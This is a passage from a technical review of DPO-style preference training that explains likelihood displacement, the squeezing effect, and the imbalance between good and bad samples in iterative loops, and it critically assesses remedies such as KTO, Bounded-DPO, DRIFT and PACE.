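A model can rank responses well but still write bad ones, so testing its ranking isn't enough. *ECHO* (2026) studies preference training that collapses a model's vocabulary, and reports that accuracy on held-out rankings was negatively correlated with an external judge's assessment across runs (ρ = −0.78). The developer should also have the new model answer the held-out prompts and compare its pass rate with the old model's. With 10,000 answers from each model, a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would mean about 50 failures instead of 100, which is very unlikely to be chance if the answers are independent. Repeated answers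 to the same prompt aren't independent, so it's better to add prompts than to sample more answers per prompt.

The share of mixed prompts, those with both right and wrong answers, is worth recording in each training round. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tracks the share of problems with at least one right answer, which is useful when right answers are rare. But in a late round that share can be close to 100% while hardly any prompts still have a wrong answer, and so hardly any are mixed.

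If the held-out test shows overfitting, a small experiment can show whether having too few distinct wrong responses is enough to cause it. The experiment uses 250 prompts from an early round, each with four right and four wrong responses. One run pairs each wrong response with a different right one, giving 1,000 pairs with 1,000 wrong responses. The other pairs one wrong response per prompt with all four right ones, giving 1,000 pairs with only 250 wrong responses. Both runs use the same prompts, right responses and amount of training, so if the second run does worse on new samples, the cause must be that it had fewer distinct wrong responses.

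## How DPO updates change the probability of rare responses

Rare wrong responses can cause problems even when the data contains enough distinct ones. When DPO lowers the probability of a response that the model rarely writes, the probabilities of other responses can change more than that of the rejected response. In many training runs, even the chosen response becomes less likely.

### The DPO gradient

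For one pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin. Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference policy doesn't change during a round, so its terms drop out, and the chain rule gives

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(chosen | x) − ∇log π(rejected | x)]

Gradient descent on L pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, both with weight β · σ(−m). This weight is β/2 when the margin m is zero and shrinks towards zero as m grows.

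The weight shrinks slowly as the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's grows. It halves when the margin reaches log 3, or about 1.1. At β = 0.1, the ratio must then be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times its value under the reference model.

The weight also does not depend on the absolute probability of the rejected response. At the start of a round every margin is zero, so a rejected response with a probability of one in a million gets the same weight as one with a probability of one half.

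### Pushing down an unlikely response

A language model turns scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" with "398" 90% of the time, "408" 9% of the time and "418" 1% of the time, and each answer has its own score. If an answer has probability p, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p. The derivative with respect to another answer's score is minus that other answer's probability. A gradient step whose only objective is to lower the log-probability of "418" therefore changes the scores of "398", "408" and "418" in proportion to +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99.

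The most likely answer gains most, although the label concerned only "418". The table shows the probabilities after one step of size 1, which is large enough to make the effect visible:

| Answer pushed down | "398" | "408" | "418" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| "398" | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| "408" | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| "418" | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

In the last row, the right answer, "408", loses more than half its probability. Most of what "398" gains comes from "408", because "418" had only one percentage point to lose. Pushing down "398" has a much smaller effect, lowering its score by only 0.10, and both other answers gain probability. If "408" had started at 90%, pushing down "418" would have helped, as it probably would in the later rounds of a successful loop.

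### Why a pair should raise the chosen response

DPO never pushes one response down without pushing another up. Suppose "408" is chosen and "418" is rejected. Pushing "408" up changes the scores of "398", "408" and "418" by −0.90, +0.91 and −0.01, and pushing "418" down changes them by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. Together these changes add up to 0, +1 and −1, so the two changes to the score of "398" cancel exactly. A step of size 1 raises the probability of "408" from 9% to 21%.

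If each response has its own independent score, a DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response, whatever the starting probabilities and step size. The update multiplies the exponential of the chosen response's score by a larger factor than it does for any other response, so the chosen response's share of the total must rise. If that probability falls in practice, the scores cannot be independent.

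A real response is a sequence of tokens, and the network computes all their scores from shared parameters. Suppose the preferred response is "17 × 24 = 408, because …" and the rejected one is "17 × 24 = 418, because …". Up to and including the equals sign, both responses contain the same tokens in the same context, so the upward and downward pushes on those tokens' probabilities cancel. At the answer, the update raises the probability of "408". After that, the contexts differ, so no upward push offsets the downward push on the rest of the rejected response.

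If every context had its own scores, the unmatched pushes couldn't lower the chosen response's probability, because its later tokens would receive only upward pushes. Shared parameters carry the effect from one context to another, and they can also lower the chosen response's probability when both responses are a single token long.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when the probability of chosen responses falls while the loss is also falling. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, but the paper calls it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse ones.

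They produced it in the simplest possible setting. They fine-tuned models to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, so some of the loss may have been temporary:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with another meaning that gained |
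|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | None listed |

In the last row, the probability shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes", which is harmless. These shifts don't require conflicts between training examples, since there was only one example. They also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and when IPO replaced DPO.

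DPO can raise the probability of a token that is in neither response of a training pair, because of how the last layer computes scores. The network summarises the context as a vector, and each token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own. Training on a pair moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen over "Never", and that along one direction "Never" has coordinate −2, "No" −1 and "Yes" +1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so a step of size 1 changes their scores by −1 and −2 respectively and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. If "No" started at 85%, "Never" at 10% and "Yes" at 5%, they end at 68%, 3% and 29%. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but both have lost probability to "Yes".

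The network also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which directly raises the probability of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement is worse when the two tokens' vectors are similar, and when the difference between them points towards the vectors of other likely tokens.

For longer responses they derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H be the sum of the context vectors at every position in a response. Then

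CHES = H_chosen · H_rejected − ‖H_chosen‖²

A higher score predicts more displacement. To test this, the pairs in UltraFeedback were ranked by score, and models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, because nearly all context vectors point partly in the same direction and a longer response adds more of them.

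The most worrying experiment used DPO to train two chat models on their own responses, with the aim of making them refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. When both responses were of the same kind, a small ranking model chose the preferred one. The refusal rate on the training requests instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out requests.

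In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, as with "Never" and "No", and probability moved to compliance. A loop that pairs the best response with the worst produces more pairs like these as its pass rate rises, because both responses are then usually good. Requiring one good and one bad response avoids most such pairs. Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

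### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse the downward push on the rejected response, as in the table of three answers. They prove that, for a softmax classifier, this push always lowers the probability of the rejected option and raises that of the most likely other option. They also describe two trends without proving them in general. All the other options tend to lose probability when one option already has most of it, and they tend to lose more when the rejected option is rarer. They call this the squeezing effect.

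One study trained language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs whose responses came from people or other models. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, the study summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data.

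This total follows the text of the chosen response, so it isn't the log-probability of any sentence the model would write. It does show that the model's predictions became more concentrated. The classifier analysis also leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this push cancels the squeezing effect when the two contexts are identical, and they expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts differ. The analysis therefore best explains what happens after two responses diverge.

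Their remedy looks odd at first. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would not be pushing down something already unlikely. They compared it with a model fine-tuned only on the chosen responses, using two language models as judges:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5 as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
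|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

With about 1,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the advantage after four passes is clear with either judge. The comparison left out responses that had degenerated into repetition, even though squeezing may cause this repetition.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. It argues that DPO's weight often shrinks too little to suppress their gradient, which fits the slow decline at β = 0.1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which draws new responses at every iteration.

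But lowering the probability of rejected responses may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the chosen and rejected halves of the DPO update separately. On data like the training set, the chosen half had most of the effect. On unfamiliar data, the rejected half worked against the direction of training at first but later helped to shape the result. The paper suggests that this may be why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

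### Rare responses in later rounds

All these experiments used one fixed set of pairs for training. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing would be more serious in iterative DPO, where each round could amplify the previous model's biases, but they didn't test this. The claims below about later rounds are therefore inferences from the gradient.

At a pass rate of 99%, bad responses make up 1% of the samples but half the responses in the training pairs. Much of the downward push on probabilities therefore applies to responses that the policy rarely writes. Squeezing is milder than the low probability of these responses suggests, because a rare response can consist almost entirely of common tokens. For example, a wrong solution may contain one digit with a probability of 1% and fifty other tokens with a probability of 95% each. Squeezing depends on the probability of each token, so it should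 be strong only at that digit. Responses written by a different model probably contain many more low-probability tokens.

Old pairs are riskier. Suppose a pair from the first round rejects "398" in favour of "408", when each had a probability of 50%, and they now stand at 1% and 99%. How hard DPO still pushes depends on the reference policy:

| Reference policy | Weight at β = 0.1, relative to a new pair | Weight at β = 1, relative to a new pair |
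|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77% | 2% |
| Latest model | 100% | 100% |

Replacing the reference resets the margin to zero, so DPO pushes down the old response at full strength even though the model has almost stopped writing it. Keeping the original reference weakens this push a great deal at β = 1 but very little at β = 0.1. SPIN reuses the previous round's pairs and replaces the reference, yet its benchmark scores rose in all four rounds, so doing both doesn't always cause visible damage. A direct test would train one copy of a late-round model on old pairs and another on the same number of fresh pairs, then compare how the probability of held-out right answers changes.

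A fall in the chosen responses' probability is also weaker evidence of damage in later rounds. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that DPO must lower this probability, because the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference equals minus a KL divergence and so can't be positive. But that average includes both good and bad responses, so it can be negative even when the good ones become more likely. If "408" rises from 50% to 73% and "398" falls from 50% to 27%, their log-probabilities change by +0.38 and −0.62, for an average of −0.12.

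The average log-probability of good responses sampled from the reference model can rise by at most log(1/pass rate), because their total probability can't exceed 1. This limit is 0.69 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. In a late round, when the pass rate is high, newly sampled good responses can therefore hardly become more likely on average. If the chosen responses in the training set gain several units of log-probability, the model is learning those particular texts.

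*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that DPO can hardly learn a chosen response that has near-zero probability under the reference model. The gradient weight starts at the same value for every pair, so the difficulty must arise during training. Suppose a human-written solution has a log-probability 200 below that of a typical response from the model. At β = 0.1, once its log-probability has risen by 50 with the rejected response unchanged, the margin is 5 and the weight has fallen to about 1% of its starting value, but three quarters of the gap remains. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune on such responses first, so that they are no longer rare when DPO begins.

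### Losses that hold the chosen response up

Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response, as Pang and colleagues did in iterative reasoning preference optimisation, counters displacement directly. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) objects that this term comes to dominate. With α, the term's weight, set to 1 and β = 0.1, the term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. The objection applies to the unnormalised term, whereas Pang and colleagues divided theirs by the response's length. For a 100-token response at the same settings, this makes DPO's push the stronger one until the margin reaches about 2.2.

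DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference. It subtracts a penalty from the margin:

m − λ · max(0, −β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)))

In the earlier example, the chosen response became half as likely and the loss still fell, with a margin of 0.39 at β = 0.1. With λ = 5, the penalty reduces that margin to 0.04. But if the rejected response falls to a ten-thousandth of its original probability instead of a hundredth, the penalised margin is 0.51. Cho and colleagues criticise the method because the loss can still approach its minimum just by making the rejected response less likely.

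Bounded-DPO limits how much the loss can fall from making the rejected response less likely. It replaces π(rejected | x) in the loss with a mixture, λπ + (1 − λ)π_ref. With λ = 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most β log 2 to the margin. For a single pair, if the loss never rises above its starting value, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the mixture can't fall below its starting value either, so the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. With many pairs, this isn't guaranteed for each one, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

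Cho and colleagues compared the losses on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO ranked first in every comparison, but each configuration ran only once, and the number of test questions alone gives standard errors of one to two points. The experiments did not cover multiple rounds, where the bound may help less because it is relative to the reference model. When a new round replaces that model, even a very rare rejected response again gets half of DPO's usual downward push.

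*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) uses a loss with no reference policy and penalises low probabilities in absolute terms. The loss combines a likelihood term for the chosen response, a penalty on very unlikely tokens in the rejected one, and a comparison term that switches off once the gap in log-probability reaches 1.5. With their settings, the penalty on a rejected token adds about 0.004 to the loss at a probability of 90% and 2.1 at 1%. This prevents training from pushing rare rejected responses down indefinitely, but it is too strong when the rejected token is a wrong digit, because once the comparison term switches off, the other terms raise the digit's probability if it is very low. Afanasyev and Iov report better results than DPO and SimPO on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

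Another option is to penalise the response that squeezing would favour. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* adds a penalty on the reference model's greedy response, which is generated by taking the most likely token at each step. The penalty applies only while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The method shares the abbreviation DPOP with DPO-Positive but is unrelated to it.

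### When the chosen likelihood gets too high

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that assign a higher likelihood to chosen responses are better models. The researchers trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each at six settings. They measured the likelihood of held-out chosen responses during training, and used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 new prompts with those of other models.

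Models had the highest win probabilities when they gave the chosen responses an intermediate likelihood. A curve with a peak fitted the results with typical errors about 25% smaller than those of a straight line. Models that gave the chosen responses a lower likelihood wrote more varied answers, while those with a higher likelihood did better on factual questions. Likelihood changed along with the settings and the length of training, so these correlations alone don't show that high likelihood made the models worse.

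The stronger evidence comes from runs in which Shi and colleagues varied the weight of a likelihood term at a fixed β. Performance changed little when the term barely affected the likelihood, and could get worse when the term raised it. This is compatible with the 11-point gain that Pang and colleagues saw from their term on GSM8K, where each problem has one right answer and variety matters less. A weight that helps with arithmetic may be too large for open-ended writing.

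Shi and colleagues also propose two warning signs that likelihood has fallen too far. The first is a decline in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose early in training and then fell, often peaking at about the same time as the win probability. Probability was concentrating on a few tokens while the chosen response was still becoming less likely, as the squeezing effect predicts. The second sign, seen under the hinge loss, is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the output more random.

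## Methods for training on unequal numbers of good and bad outputs

Keeping the chosen response's probability from falling changes how DPO uses each pair, but it doesn't produce more pairs. In a round of 1,000 prompts with eight samples each and a pass rate of 99%, only about 77 prompts have both right and wrong responses, so DPO can't use most of the 7,920 right ones. A loss that takes single responses labelled "good" or "bad" can use all of them.

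### KTO

The best-known loss of this kind is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, which holds that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Let r be the log-ratio log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) and z the reference point. The loss for one response is

good: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

bad: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

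The weight λ_D applies to good responses, called "desirable" in the paper, and λ_U applies to bad ones, called "undesirable". Training lowers the loss by raising r above z for good responses and lowering it below z for bad ones.

The reference point z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average of r over the policy's own responses. If an update raises r for a good response only by raising it for most of the policy's responses, z rises too and the loss barely falls. Sampling from the policy to measure z would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, averaging r over these pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing z lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 53.5% to 49.5%.

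KTO pushes on a response with strength λβ · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), where u = β(r − z). The push is largest when r equals z and falls to 7% of that maximum when u is 4 or −4. DPO, by contrast, pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly, and gives a pair with a margin of −4 nearly twice the weight of a new pair. KTO is safer when a label is wrong. If the checker mistakenly marks a good response as bad when the model already rates it highly, the label has little effect on KTO's update.

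This protection is weak in a late round. At a pass rate of 99%, good responses can hardly become more likely on average, so a good response mislabelled "bad" stays close to the reference point, where KTO pushes its probability down most strongly. KTO can also learn too little from correct examples that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest countering this with a smaller β and more passes over the data, but more passes also give the model more chances to memorise a scarce class.

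To offset unequal counts, they recommend choosing the weights so that

λ_D · (number of good responses) / (λ_U · (number of bad responses))

lies between 1 and 1.5. For the late round above, if λ_D is 1, λ_U should be between 66 and 99. They found this range by experiment, and it is only a rough guide. With equal numbers of good and bad responses, raising λ_D from 1 to 1.33 lowered GSM8K accuracy from 53.5% to 52.0%, and accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 45.4%. Where avoiding harm matters more than writing the best answer, they suggest favouring the bad class instead.

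The weights equalise the total push from each class, but they add no information. Giving 80 bad responses a weight of 99 is much like repeating each one 99 times. If the responses are independent, their combined push is about ten times as noisy as the push from 7,920 distinct bad responses. The push also varies between batches. With the batch size of 32 used in the KTO experiments, 72% of batches would contain no bad response, and most of the rest would contain only one, with a weight of 99. Many training programs shrink unusually large gradients, which would undo part of the weighting.

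### Removing good examples or bad ones

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the weights by randomly discarding up to 90% of the good responses and keeping all the bad ones. When they discarded 90%, they set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. The resulting Llama-7B model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because DPO was a weak baseline at this model size. In the same paper, preference training of models with up to 7 billion parameters added almost nothing to ordinary fine-tuning. KTO could therefore have lost much of its advantage and still beaten DPO. The data also combined three public datasets, so a tenth of the good responses was probably still thousands of examples. If the model had first been fine-tuned on chosen responses, as was usual in the paper, it had already seen some of the discarded good responses.

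Two other experiments give better evidence that KTO doesn't need pairs, though neither tests unequal numbers of good and bad outputs. On UltraFeedback, KTO scored 50.0% on GSM8K when trained on only one response from each pair, compared with 53.5% when trained on both and 40.0% for DPO. On a dataset of human conversations, keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. The KTO model trained on the rest won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers, against 60.0% for DPO. This difference is too small to be conclusive, because each figure has a 90% interval of nearly 4 points either way.

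In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) used a version of KTO to train a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Such a model can't compute the exact probability of a response, so they used an estimate. Removing either good or bad examples from the training data lowered the trained model's win rate against the original model, but removing good examples lowered it much more.

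The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different baselines. Jindal and colleagues compared each model with the untrained one, so any loss of benefit would show. The comparison with DPO on Llama-7B would reveal a loss only if it was large enough to put KTO behind. The diffusion study also had fewer examples. Its training set had about 13,500 responses, so if half were good, a tenth of those would be fewer than 700.

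The reference point may have made the damage worse. Jindal and colleagues replaced z with the average reward in the batch, which shifts towards the more common class, as it does in BCO. If there are ten bad responses for each good one, and the rewards after multiplying by β are −2 for bad responses and 2 for good ones, the average is −1.6. A good response is then so far above the reference point that it gets only about a tenth of the push that a bad response gets. The class weights don't correct this, because they offset only the difference in numbers. With a reference point of 0, both classes would get the same push per response before weighting.

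This problem affects whichever class is scarcer, so it can't explain why losing good examples hurt more. Data quality is a likelier reason. When a language model compared the dataset's responses with those of the original model, the good ones won 70.1% of the time and the bad ones 47.3%. The good responses were clearly better than what the original model already wrote, but the bad ones were only slightly worse, so learning to avoid them may not have taught the model much.

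In a late round of a loop, by contrast, the model usually writes good responses, and the bad ones are its remaining mistakes. The diffusion study therefore doesn't show that a shortage of bad examples is harmless at that stage. That study and the KTO tests used fixed datasets.

### Imbalance within a pair

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, study an imbalance that can occur even with equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses. They ask how much the prompt helps the model predict each response in a pair, and measure it as

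I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H(y) is the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions without the prompt, and H(y | x) is the same average with it. A large gap between the I values of the chosen and rejected responses means the prompt makes one of them much more predictable than the other.

One study split 20,000 preference pairs from a safety dataset at the median gap, then used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Qwen2 and Mistral, on each half. Models trained on the half with larger gaps had higher margins during training but lower safety scores. Mistral did better when trained on the half with smaller gaps, by 1.28 points on StrongReject, which tests responses to harmful requests, by 4 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and by 1.35% and 0.45% on two general benchmarks. Qwen2 showed a similar pattern on safety and little difference on the general benchmarks.

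These differences are too small to establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the larger gaps caused overfitting. StrongReject has 313 prompts, so 1.28 points is four prompts. The 4 points on XSTest are eight prompts out of 200. If each prompt is an independent success or failure, the standard error of each XSTest score is nearly 3 points. The main results have no error bars, so it isn't clear how much the scores would change with another training run.

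A large difference in safety scores would not show overfitting by itself. The two halves contain different pairs, and the pairs with larger gaps may be easier to tell apart. For example, a brief refusal and a detailed harmful answer differ in many obvious ways. DPO could reach a high margin on such pairs without memorising any of them, and the model could do worse on the benchmarks because it learns less from easy pairs. To test for overfitting, one could hold out some pairs from each half and check whether the margin is much lower on them than on the training pairs.

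Their remedy, Balanced DPO, multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO margin by separate weights:

λ_w = 2 · I_l^α / (I_w^α + I_l^α)

λ_l = 2 · I_w^α / (I_w^α + I_l^α)

The subscript w marks the chosen response and l the rejected one. The response with more information gets the smaller weight. With α set to 1.5, as in the paper, an I_w of 2 and an I_l of 1 give the chosen response a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one a weight of 1.48. A further factor keeps the overall size of the gradient close to DPO's.

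On StrongReject, Qwen2's score rose from 84.0% with DPO to 92.0% with Balanced DPO, and Mistral's rose from 70.3% to 73.5%. Qwen2's gain is too large to come from the choice of prompts alone, but it is somewhat optimistic because Zhao and colleagues chose α by comparing Qwen2's StrongReject scores. The weights alone raised Qwen2's score by only 1.3 points, and the scaling factor alone raised it by 2.6. Most of the gain appeared only when both were used, so it is weak evidence that correcting the information gap caused the improvement.

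The method could cause trouble in a loop on mathematics problems. When two solutions begin with the same words, DPO's upward and downward pushes on those words cancel. With weights of 0.52 and 1.48, the pushes no longer cancel, and the shared opening becomes less likely even though nothing is wrong with it. Safety pairs are less affected because a refusal and a harmful answer seldom begin alike. Computing the information scores added a moderate 0.4 hours to 1.5 hours of training, and a loop would have to recompute them for each round's new responses.

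### User complaints as rejected responses

Deployed chatbots often receive more complaints than praise. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 88,920 conversations between users and ChatGPT. GPT-4 had labelled about 12% of them as containing signs of dissatisfaction and 5% as containing signs of satisfaction.

DRIFT first trains the model on 491 pairs in which ChatGPT gave a poor answer and then a better one after the user complained. Each later round works as follows:

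1. Take every response that drew a complaint as a rejected response.
2. Show the current model the conversation, including the complaint, and ask for a better answer.
3. Use that new answer as the chosen response.
4. Train with DPO for one pass over the pairs.

The rejected responses stay the same in every round, while the chosen ones are new. This avoids a shortage of bad examples, but nobody checks that the new answer is better than the old one. The formula Pan and colleagues derived for DPO's target policy implies that a response becomes more likely if the current model writes it more often than ChatGPT did in its unsuccessful replies. Any habit that distinguishes the two models can grow this way, as superstition did under Roe and colleagues' pairing rule. Including the complaint in the prompt gives the model some real guidance but doesn't remove the effect of the pairing rule.

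Wang and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and on AlpacaEval. These are the scores after the first stage and after two further rounds on all the complaints:

| Measure | 7B, first stage | 7B, DRIFT | 14B, first stage | 14B, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 49.1 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 42.7% | 46.6% | 40.3% | 45.3% |
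| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 42.1% | 42.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% |

The WildBench scores improved, but the gain on AlpacaEval almost disappeared after the length correction. Longer answers may therefore account for much of the higher win rate. An unchecked pairing rule would amplify this tendency towards longer answers.

In a five-round run with the smaller model, DRIFT's WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. SPIN and a form of iterative DPO peaked in the first round and then declined. Wang and colleagues attribute DRIFT's stability to its fresh chosen responses, and they prove that its gradient doesn't vanish. But they assume that a fixed share of pairs always has a margin low enough to give a useful gradient, which is most of what they need to prove.

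SPIN's WildBench score fell from 48.7 for the original 7-billion-parameter model to 37.9 after two rounds. This may simply be because its chosen responses, which were ChatGPT's replies to satisfied users, were worse than what Qwen2.5 already wrote. The loss trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, so weak ones would lower its quality even if they were fresh.

DRIFT was also tested with about 4,000 complaints instead of 11,000. After two rounds, training on the larger set gave WildBench scores that were 0.6 points higher for the smaller model and 0.7 points higher for the larger one. After one round, it gave lower scores for both models. Having nearly three times as many rejected responses therefore made little difference, perhaps because 4,000 were already enough.

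This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing class imbalance in a loop. It changed the supply of complaints, but each complaint was still paired with exactly one chosen response, so the numbers of good and bad responses stayed equal. None of the studies varies the ratio of good to bad outputs over several rounds. A test of this could run the same loop with 4,000, 400 and 80 distinct bad responses per round while keeping the prompts, the number of pairs and the amount of training constant.

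### Better chosen responses

If good responses are scarce or poor, collecting more rejected ones may not help much. Pan and colleagues found that raising the quality of the chosen responses improved DPO even when the rejected responses improved by the same amount, so a wide gap between the two isn't necessary. They argue that the common practice of picking pairs with a large quality gap works mainly because it also selects higher-quality chosen responses.

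The theoretical reason is that DPO's target depends on how much more often a response appears among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If the chosen answers are nearly always "408", training will favour "408" whether the rejected ones are mostly "398" or mostly "418". Changing the chosen answers to "398", however, would change the result completely.

They also prove that DPO can't make a good response more likely if it never appears in the comparisons. They state that its probability stays exactly the same, but for a softmax policy only its score does. In the earlier example with three answers, training on the pair "408" over "418" left the score of "398" unchanged, but its probability fell from 90% to 78% because "408" gained probability. Either way, if the model never writes a correct answer to a problem, the loop needs another way to get one.

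Rao and colleagues propose having the model correct a wrong solution instead of sampling until a correct one turns up. Their method, PACE, samples two solutions to each mathematics problem. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary preference pair. If both are right, PACE discards the problem. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of its attempts and the stored answer, and prompts it to find the mistake and rewrite the solution.

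A model given the answer can invent steps that seem to lead to it. PACE therefore removes the final answer from the rewritten solution and has the model complete the solution again from the reasoning alone. It keeps the solution only if the model reaches the stored answer. A kept solution becomes the chosen response, and the original attempt becomes the rejected one.

The table compares PACE with iterative DPO after four rounds. Accuracy is the average on five mathematics benchmarks, and time is the relative processing time per problem:

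| Model | DPO, 2 samples | DPO, 16 samples | PACE | Time: 2 samples, 16 samples, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 20.7% | 22.2% | 0.8, 4.0, 0.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 0.9, 5.2, 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 57.6% | 1.4, 7.2, 1.7 |

PACE was about as accurate as DPO with 16 samples and took roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time. But DPO with two samples was nearly as accurate as PACE and at least as fast. The synthetic solutions therefore added at most 0.9 points. The reported uncertainties are 0.2 to 0.7 points, so some of these gains could be due to chance.

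The pair counts also suggest that synthesis played a small part on Llama. Two-sample DPO produced 5,246 pairs and PACE 6,197, so perhaps only 15% of PACE's pairs came from rewriting. On the smaller Qwen3 model, two-sample DPO produced 3,479 pairs and PACE 10,717. This tripling raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

When Rao and colleagues made the data faulty by replacing a fifth of the stored answers with "0", PACE reached 20.4% accuracy in the fourth round, higher than DPO with either two or 16 samples. The check on rewritten solutions probably helped, since sound reasoning seldom leads to a false answer. On the correct data, removing that check lowered accuracy from 22.2% to 21.0%, and giving the model the stored answer without its own failed attempt lowered it to 18.0%.

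Synthesis applies only to problems with a pass rate near 0%. In a late round, when wrong answers are scarce, PACE discards most problems because both samples are right. A developer could prompt the model to write wrong solutions on purpose, but these might not resemble its genuine mistakes.

### Capping, sampling, pooling and reweighting

Simpler remedies keep the usual loop but change how it collects or uses samples. The table shows how they apply to the late round of 1,000 prompts with eight samples each, where only 80 of the 8,000 responses are bad.

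| Remedy | Distinct bad responses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow one pair per bad response | 80 | Only 80 pairs to train on |
| Use every response once, with class weights | 80 | Much noisier updates |
| Take 100 samples per prompt | 1,000 | 12.5 times as much sampling and checking |
| Add the samples from rounds at 50% and 95% | 4,480 | Longer training, much of it on old mistakes |

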